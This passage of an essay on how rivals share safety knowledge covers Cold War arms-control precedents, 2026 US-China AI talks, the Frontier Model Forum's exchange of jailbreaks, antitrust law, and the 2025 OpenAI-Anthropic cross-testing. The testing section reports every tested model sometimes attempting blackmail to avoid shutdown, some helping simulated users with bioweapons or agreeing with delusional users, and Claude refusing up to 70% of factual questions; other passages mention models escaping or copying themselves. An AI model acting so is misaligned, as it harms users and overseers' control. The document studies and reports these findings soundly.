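In 1990 the two governments agreed on a protocol that allowed both kinds of measurement, and the treaty came into force that December. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test, so the two sides never had to use the agreed methods to settle a dispute about a later Soviet explosion. Still, they had stopped disputing each other's numbers and accepted a common procedure for producing them, without either side having to give up its aims.

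### The biological weapons convention

In April 1972, a month before they signed the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. The Soviet Union then expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. From the mid-1970s, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories with a civilian cover. In 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat for more than a decade.

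The governments used the same terms but acted in opposite ways. The shared terms may even have helped to hide the difference, because an institute that grows dangerous bacteria can truthfully say that vaccine research requires them, and the convention permits such research. The convention also had no inspectors, so a government's signature was not reliable evidence of what it did in its laboratories.

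The record of the ABM Treaty suggests that Soviet dishonesty does not fully explain all this. The Soviet Union broke that treaty too, by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983, the United States complained for years, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. The Soviet government cheated on both agreements, but only the ABM Treaty dealt with objects that the other side could see. AI falls somewhere between the two, because a satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what anybody is training inside it.

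Ken Alibek, who was deputy head of Biopreparat before moving to the United States in 1992, describes in a memoir how people in the Soviet biological weapons programme justified their work. They assumed that the Americans were cheating as well and that President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 had been a trick. Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. Until then he had not believed that the Americans meant to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, although he had read the same text as they had for years.

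### Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Tensions were already high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier, and the first American Pershing II missiles, which could reach Soviet territory in minutes, were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

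Historians disagree about how close this came to disaster. Some compare it with the Cuban missile crisis. In 1990 an advisory board to the American president reviewed the secret evidence and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. Others, such as Simon Miles in a 2020 article, find little sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week. The Soviet government also had a reason to exaggerate its fear, because it was campaigning to turn Western opinion against the new missiles. Much of the Soviet record remains closed, but the available records are better evidence of real anxiety in parts of the Soviet armed forces and intelligence services than of a near-war.

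The way Soviet intelligence collected its evidence matters more to the question of shared understanding than how frightened the leaders were. Since 1981 the KGB had been asking its officers abroad to report signs of a coming nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later said that his colleagues didn't believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Officers were told to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors aren't paid. Headquarters chose its indicators based on a wrong picture of how Britain worked, then received reports that seemed to confirm its fears.

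Soviet intelligence already knew about the exercise and followed it closely, but a real attack begun under cover of an exercise might have looked much the same. To tell the difference, Soviet analysts needed a correct idea of what NATO's leaders were prepared to do, and more facts about the exercise would not have given them that.

The scare may have improved understanding on the American side. Reagan wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets seemed so afraid of an attack that somebody ought to tell them nobody was planning one. If the fear was partly staged, Reagan drew the conclusion that Soviet leaders wanted. But his conclusion was also largely true, judging by what the Soviet officers later told BDM.

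### Human control and red lines

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

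Neither country can inspect the software in the other's command centres, so neither can verify that the other is keeping to the statement. It is still fairly believable, because no government wants a computer to start a nuclear war for it. The statement is harder to apply if a president has a few minutes to decide on a launch and an AI system sorts the warnings and recommends a response. The president would make the decision, but mostly from information the AI supplied. Biden and Xi did not settle whether that counts as human control.

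The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023, with the Pugwash conferences as an obvious model. Participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. Under one of these, a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The others covered deceiving its makers, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out serious cyberattacks.

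These researchers share a vocabulary and probably much of a mental model, but they don't yet share a way to measure whether an AI system has crossed the line on self-improvement. If a system writes most of the code for its successor while an engineer approves each change without reading it closely, one participant might say the system had crossed the line and another that it had not.

The organisers also invite people who already take the danger seriously, so the agreement among them doesn't show what their governments think. Pugwash had a similar difficulty because the Soviet government vetted its delegates, who were rarely free to speak for themselves, though it was also more likely to listen to them afterwards. Some of the Chinese participants in IDAIS advise their government on AI, so the meetings may have a route to officials like the one from Keldysh to Brezhnev, but outsiders can't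 easily tell whether it is working.

### A report that records disagreement

The International AI Safety Report is a more ambitious attempt to establish common facts. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026. Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided what went in. They summarise research on what AI can do, its risks and how developers might reduce them, but don't recommend policies.

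China, Britain and the European Union backed the 2026 edition, but the United States, which had backed the previous one, did not. This shared account of the evidence therefore lacks the support of the government with the most influence over the leading developers.

Governments can back the report without committing to believe it, which probably makes it easier to get a wide range of them to take part. The writers also avoid false consensus by setting out where experts differ. They record a disagreement about loss of control, in which AI systems would come to act outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Some experts think this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve serious attention. The writers also report that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect employment and wages to fall considerably.

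An account of the disagreement may be more useful to rivals than a statement that everyone could sign. An official in Beijing who reads the section on loss of control learns what researchers disagree about and what evidence each camp relies on. But the disagreement is among researchers and cuts across countries, so the official does not learn what the American government believes, or what it would do if a model in a Chinese laboratory began to behave dangerously.

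### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments began discussing AI again in 2026. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

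| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American and Chinese texts match almost word for word except for the name of the subject. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but it isn't in the Chinese text. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so an official who took the American wording in that sense might not report an accident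 with an ordinary model. The difference could still be harmless, since each side presumably knows what the other means. But American and Chinese negotiators in the laboratory began with less similar mental models than pairs from the same country, even though they had identical lists of issues.

Defining an incident matters more than naming the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents with their models. But nobody has announced who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. It required each country to notify the other immediately if an unexplained incident might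 lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects that might create such a risk.

A similar list for AI might include the theft of a powerful model, or a model that has copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control. Governments would have mixed feelings about reporting either. A government that reported an escaped model would give the other side a few hours to protect its networks, but it would also reveal how capable the model is and admit that somebody failed to contain it. The other side would then have to decide whether to believe the message. If a Chinese AI agent damaged an American power grid, Beijing would call it an accident whether or not it was one. American officials would learn more from records of what the agent did, which their specialists could examine, than from Beijing's message.

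In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The article adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

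Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described their agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first version covers a drone that picks its own target, but the other two might not if a single drone strike isn't major. The agreement is the broadest commitment on military AI that the two countries have made, but there is no common text, so each can later cite the version that suits it. Bessent's remarks, as AsiaOne reports them, don't mention exchanging testing methods.

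Competition continued that week. On the Monday, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, closing off some of the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. After the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. American developers have also been working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. This competition does not make the dialogue insincere, since the Joint Verification Experiment also took place between governments that were aiming missiles at each other.

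A more practical weakness is that the AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The two sides may also want different things from the talks. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the dialogue serves American security because it offers insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They may be right, but Chinese officials can read these comments too, which gives them a reason to send people who know little.

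So far the American and Chinese governments share most of a vocabulary and have made a broad promise about military decisions. They have not announced a common measurement, and testing is the most promising way to get one. The 1988 American-Soviet experiment worked because each side measured the same explosion with its own instruments. American and Chinese government testers could likewise run their own tests for dangerous abilities on the same model. If they chose a model that its developer had already published in full, neither country would have to open a laboratory to the other. If the Americans found that the model could help someone attack a power grid and the Chinese found that it could not, the two teams could compare their methods to find out why. They would have to withhold some details, because a good test of whether a model can assist an attack contains a lot of information about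 how to carry one out.

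## The information-sharing agreement among frontier AI companies

American AI companies were exchanging safety information well before the US and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. They do it through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in March 2025 all six signed an agreement to tell each other about certain dangers. This arrangement is the closest there is to a test of whether rival frontier developers can pool what they know.

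### What the members may tell each other

The agreement is voluntary. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members exchange three categories of information, and only among themselves.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What a report could reveal about its sender |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), poisoned training data | A flaw in its safeguards, which rivals may have too |
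| Threats | Who is attacking, by what route, and the traces they leave | Very little |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, ability to act autonomously | How advanced its next model is |

The last column is an inference, not part of the agreement, but it suggests which reports members will be slowest to send. A company loses little by sharing a jailbreak, and it benefits if a rival avoids a scandal that would hurt them all. But if it reports that an unreleased model has become very good at hacking, its rivals learn that a large advance is possible and may speed up their own work.

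None of the categories covers release dates, training plans or what a company would do if a rival slowed down. In team research terms, the members share knowledge about the task but hardly any about each other. North could learn every method that defeats South's safeguards and still not know whether South would hold back a dangerous model.

The Forum may also have created a modest transactive memory by helping engineers learn whom to call at other companies, which a shared database would not do. Before the agreement, it arranged for Anthropic and OpenAI to notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks and about criminals' use of their models. The Forum's policy brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published that May, defends the narrow scope partly on the ground that it brings together the teams who fix these problems.

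Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. Nobody can fully enforce this limit. Suppose one member reports that a type of training exercise unexpectedly made its model better at breaking into computers. Another member's safety staff may use the report to design a test, but they can't forget it when a colleague asks how to make the next model better at programming. The rule probably works well for information about jailbreaks, which has few other uses, and badly for findings about how models gain abilities.

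### What outsiders cannot check

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* of February 2026 that its members had successfully shared information of the kinds the agreement covers. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It didn't mention any warnings about dangerous capabilities, which in theory are what members would share least.

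The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts and to build sets of test questions. A dual-use prompt is one that could come from an honest or a dishonest person, such as a question about how a toxin affects nerve cells. Shared guidance would help even if the members agreed on nothing else, because if North refuses such a question and South answers it, a poisoner will go to South.

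In its May brief, the Forum also says that shared information has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe any of them. Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer who studies cooperation between AI companies, noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that very few details of how the exchange works were public, and that is still true. The Forum has not published how many reports members send, so readers can't tell whether they share ten jailbreaks a year or ten thousand.

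Outsiders also do not know how quickly the reports arrive. A company that finds a jailbreak affecting several models has a reason to repair its own model before telling anyone. After the repair, it has a reason to keep waiting, because its product is safer than its competitors' for a while. A report sent six weeks late would still count.

The hardest thing to observe is what members withhold. In Toma and Butera's study, competing students kept mentioning facts that everybody had while holding back the ones that only they knew. An exchange among companies could likewise look busy while members shared mostly what the others already knew. The only early exchanges that the Forum has identified by content concerned material that Anthropic and OpenAI also published. Later exchanges may have gone much further, but there is no way to tell. Government auditors were able to check how much data the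 airlines shared. The Forum has published no comparable audit, although it could publish the number of reports and the typical delay without exposing anyone's secrets.

The Forum's argument for confidentiality is reasonable. In the May brief, the Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that a report will bring a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss. It therefore wants formal reporting to governments to cover clearly defined serious incidents, and prefers to leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. The airlines' experience with fear of punishment supports this. But airlines work under a regulator that already knows a great deal about flying. If AI companies keep the early warnings among themselves, governments will depend on the companies to learn that something is going wrong.

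### A common opponent

The members' best-known cooperation is against the copying of their models. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but American developers accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale, in breach of the terms of service. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

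Pooling information helps AI companies detect copying for much the same reason it helps airlines spot a rare malfunction. Suppose someone trying to copy AI models wants three million answers and spreads the questions over 30,000 accounts, split evenly among three companies. Each company sees 10,000 accounts asking 100 questions each, which looks like ordinary use. If the companies compare network addresses and patterns in the questions, they may find that the accounts belong together.

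It isn't clear how far the cooperation went. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional hearing that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust law had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes these remarks and concludes that the companies are not working together to stop the copying. Both accounts can be right if the companies compared signs of copying but each decided alone how to respond.

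This work has a safety argument as well as a commercial one. Meserole (2026) points out in his written evidence, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, that a copied model acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards. According to Just Security, he also said that the American lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6, partly because of distillation. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber abilities between closed and openly published models had narrowed similarly, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 in mid-2026. Neither figure shows how much of the change is due to copying, because Chinese developers were also making their own progress.

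OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have unusually similar interests here. Copying costs all three money, and a company that reports a suspicious account reveals almost nothing about how it trains its own models. The case therefore shows that fierce competitors can set up an exchange within months when an outsider threatens them all. It provides much less evidence about whether one of them would send a warning if doing so meant losing its lead over the other two.

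SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does not belong to the Forum, and neither does any startup. Chinese developers could hardly join, because the exchange exists partly to catch them. A jailbreak that works on American models may well work on a Chinese one, but the Forum won't tell the people who run it. The Forum said in its February update that it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies, but did not name any. Currarini and Feri showed that pairs and small groups of firms can find it profitable to exchange information when a whole industry does not, so the present membership may be easier to sustain than a larger one that would do more for safety.

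### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts condemn the worst kinds, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains how these rules apply to AI companies.

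Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is fairly safe legally. Working together on unreleased models is riskier, because each company learns what the other is about to sell. An agreement to pause is the riskiest. If North and South promise to stop developing a certain kind of model whenever a test reveals a dangerous ability, a court could see two competitors agreeing to produce less, which is a classic antitrust offence. Just Security adds that public safety has not been a successful justification even under the rule of reason.

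The law is most severe on the agreement that could matter most. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of hazards, both companies would prefer that they both hold back, but neither gains by doing it alone. They need a mutual promise to hold back, which is also what two companies would sign if they wanted to keep prices up.

Doubt about the law can stop companies from sharing information that they may legally share. A researcher who finds a flaw may have to wait for a lawyer's opinion before calling a counterpart at another company, and may decide not to call. Competitors could once consult general guidelines from 2000, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew them in December 2024. The two agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. Companies can ask the agencies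 about a particular plan, but an answer often takes months.

New guidance would be quicker than a law but would protect companies less, because guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the courts. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, and in 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption.

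### A bill, and a company that says it doesn't need one

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, joined House members from both parties in introducing a similar exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to such harms.

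Companies could exchange information about these risks in good faith. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of a model if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to do. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows other purposes only if they make up an insubstantial part of the action. The government could still go to court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

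The exclusive-purpose test is hard to meet when a company has mixed motives. Suppose North and South both delay their new models for two months to repair a safeguard. South needed the time anyway to finish a data centre, and its sales manager writes to a colleague that the delay is a gift. South's safety staff may have been sincere, but the company would struggle to prove that the repair was its only purpose. A cautious lawyer might advise against the agreement even with the exemption in force.

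Critics of cooperation worry instead that the exemption protects too much. The bill's part on exchanging information expressly rules out price-fixing and market-sharing, but its part on delays does not. An agreement to release fewer models can raise prices even if no one mentions a price. The bill would also keep the companies' notices from the public, so a customer or small competitor harmed by a delay might never learn of the agreement. Just Security's article calls abuse highly unlikely, but its authors advised the bill's sponsors through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill.

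Smaller firms could lose in either case. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment company that backs many startups, argues in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) that legal uncertainty hurts small firms most because they can't afford to have lawyers examine every joint project. It wants clear protection that takes account of market power. Such a rule would presumably give the least protection to an exchange among six of the largest technology companies, which also train most of the models that people fear. No rule seems to satisfy both concerns fully. An exemption that let any developer exchange technical warnings would carry little danger of collusion, much less than an exemption for joint delays.

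The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese copying. Google is the only Forum member among the supporters listed in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Another supporter, Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

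OpenAI soon gave some support to the suspicion that the law was partly an excuse. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He also cited the airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI had earlier been among the companies that asked the government to act on this problem. It may have been thinking only of common standards, which carry less legal risk than a joint delay. It may also have judged that no prosecutor would go after safety work while the public was so worried about AI. Either way, the legal barrier to talking, at least, looks lower than the companies had suggested.

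A person told Bloomberg that Banks and Schiff's bill had by then become part of the annual defence bill. Bloomberg reported in the same article that the chances of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year were slim.

### Calling for restraint in public

Public statements by AI executives caused the worry that month. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. Altman then told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

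The negotiators in Choi's study cooperated more when they knew that they and their opponent saw the situation the same way, and public statements like these may have a similar effect. Each company now knows that the others are at least willing to support restraint publicly. Public statements also avoid some of the legal difficulty, because a company that decides on its own to slow down has not made an agreement with anyone.

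But these statements are weak evidence of what a company intends, because a sincere executive and an insincere one might say the same thing. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not how fast it is training the next one, so a company could praise restraint without slowing down. The statements would mean more if each company had committed to something its competitors could check, such as a limit on its computing power until a certain date.

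### An aviation agency, a brokers' watchdog and a nuclear inspectorate

The heads of the three companies had already reached similar positions on regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the proposals they had published by July 2026. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, under a US-led system. They also wanted regulation to cover the few models that could cause a catastrophe and leave the rest of the industry alone.

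They disagreed about who should have final authority. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the start to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like FINRA, which is funded by American stockbrokers and regulates them under federal supervision. It would begin with voluntary reviews, which might later become a condition of selling a model. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example and proposed an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies and reward compliance with access to the best models.

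The three proposals reflect similar views of the danger but different views of authority. If a new AI model failed a test just before its release, Amodei's agency could forbid the release, whereas Hassabis's body might at first only be able to advise against it.

The companies also agreed less once legislators had drafted a specific bill. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes two versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic endorsed one that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and allowed the state to sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Both companies had supported "independent testing", but they had different ideas of what a company should have to do.

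The same article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning politicians about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can't withdraw such a model or repair its safeguards after release, so the concern is real. Both companies would also gain if these competing models faced stricter rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among the critics who see a danger of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape safety rules to keep others out. Concern about safety and commercial self-interest would lead to the same lobbying, so the lobbying is poor evidence for either motive.

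### The planned standards body

Hassabis's idea went furthest. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing it before Amodei's essay. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

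By late September the companies had decided to go ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives the date they hoped for as the end of 2026 or early 2027. They had provisionally named the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and were considering candidates to lead it.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives a fuller account of the plan. The new body would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, settle how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing office. No one had announced what the body could do to a company that ignored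 its standards.

FINRA is a misleading comparison for the new authority. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal regulator supervises it. But an AI company that disliked the new authority's standards could presumably leave.

Even so, common rules could help rivals learn more from each other. An accredited auditor could confirm that every member had run a required test, so that none could hide a bad result by claiming it never ran the test. A shared definition of an accident would also let North and South compare their accident numbers.

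Membership is again the weak point, because Meta and the developers of open models were not expected to be among the first companies assessed. The standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry. Google could easily pay for an audit that costs $3 million, to take an invented figure, but the same audit could ruin a company with $10 million in the bank. If small developers have no say in what the audit covers, they have good reason to distrust the people who designed it, even if each requirement is sensible.

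A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a more basic objection, that companies and politicians sometimes create an organisation to answer public concern. The objection is hard to dismiss because three of the Forum's founders are now planning a second body with overlapping aims.

### Similar thresholds, different lines

Any common standard would have to deal with the companies' existing safety frameworks, in which each developer names the abilities it considers dangerous and says what it will do when a model acquires them. The companies revise these frameworks often. The table paraphrases some of the thresholds in force in late 2025.

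| Danger | OpenAI ("high") | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and use of important flaws | No formal threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
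| Speeding up AI research | Is like giving every researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant | Can fully do the job of a junior remote researcher | Has already made AI progress much faster than in the past |

The three companies worry about the same things, and a researcher who collected paired judgments from their safety staff would probably find high similarity. But the companies set their thresholds differently. OpenAI and Anthropic consider what a model enables a person to do, while Google DeepMind also considers how much harm is likely to follow. A model that could teach a biology graduate to produce a known toxin might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, if Google DeepMind's safety staff thought that few graduates would ever try.

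The thresholds for AI research differ even more. A model might be an excellent assistant to every engineer long before it could replace a junior colleague, and it could do either without yet speeding up the field. Three companies with identical models could therefore truthfully disagree about whether AI research had crossed a dangerous threshold.

Companies also use the word "critical" differently, which adds to the confusion. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers. In OpenAI's framework "critical" is the level above "high", while Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "critical capability levels", including the lowest. A hurried official could easily take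 an announcement from one company to mean the same as one from the other.

Companies that want to warn each other about a capability would therefore do better to send the test and score than the name of the threshold. A committee of the American standards organisation INCITS is working on a common framework, which Meserole mentioned in the June testimony. Until it exists, a rival that receives a report in the Forum's third category has to translate it into the terms of its own framework before acting on it.

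### Keeping findings from everyone else

Rivals can also cooperate by agreeing on what to withhold from the public. In July 2026 Anthropic publicly described new weaknesses that its Claude model had helped find in a proposed signature scheme and a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result threatened systems in use, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

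A weakness in a cipher that banks already use would be harder to handle, because publishing it could help attackers before anyone replaced the cipher. If North and South each found such a weakness, they might agree to tell the government and keep the details from everyone else.

Holding back publication in this way is easier for competitors than sharing. Each company would like the credit for a famous result, and each might publish early for fear that the other will. If both hold back, neither loses the credit to the other. A breach by publication would be obvious at once, whereas a company that has promised to share can withhold a report without the others noticing. Holding back also doesn't require either company to tell the other what it has found.

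The arrangement would leave people outside it worse off. Developers elsewhere, with models only months behind, would have made no promise and might find the same weakness. A bank deciding whether to replace its encryption would not know it had a reason to hurry.

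## When one organisation tests another's AI models

A company depends less on what a rival chooses to report in a safety warning if it can test the rival's model itself. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August.

### What the two companies found

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and the Claude models can do this too.

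OpenAI (2025) reports that it tested the Claude models through a public interface, and that both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Otherwise, each company had roughly the same access to the other's models as a paying customer. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access in a separate dispute over its terms of use.

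The table gives the main results from OpenAI's report and from Anthropic's, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Getting a model to reveal a secret password | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 never revealed it |
| OpenAI | 60 forbidden requests, each disguised in about 20 ways | All the reasoning models resisted well, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 less so |
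| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70%, while OpenAI's answered nearly all and made more errors |
| OpenAI | 13 scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or lie, 100 runs each | Almost no difference between the companies |
| Anthropic | Simulated users who want help with drugs, bioweapons or terrorism | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped much more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
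| Anthropic | Simulated users with delusions | Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up agreeing with them |
| Anthropic | A chance to avoid shutdown through blackmail | Every model sometimes tried it |

These results are a poor basis for ranking the models, because each company built its tests around its own models. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude trick prompts that people had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. The Claude models resisted these prompts better than o3 did. This shows that the Claude models don't share those weaknesses, but they may have others that nobody looked for. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score its test conversations, and acknowledges that this could have introduced bias. Most of Anthropic's tests also used a text format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

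Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of what it measured. This comparison is easier to trust than others because a company has little reason to exaggerate a result that favours a rival.

### The same behaviour, read two ways

The exercise was most informative where a score didn't match the model's behaviour. One of OpenAI's disguised requests came from a landlord who wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly, and OpenAI's automatic grader passed it. Opus 4 told the landlord to choose tenants by credit, income and references, and to apply the same criteria to everyone. The grader marked this response as a failure, though it didn't help the landlord discriminate.

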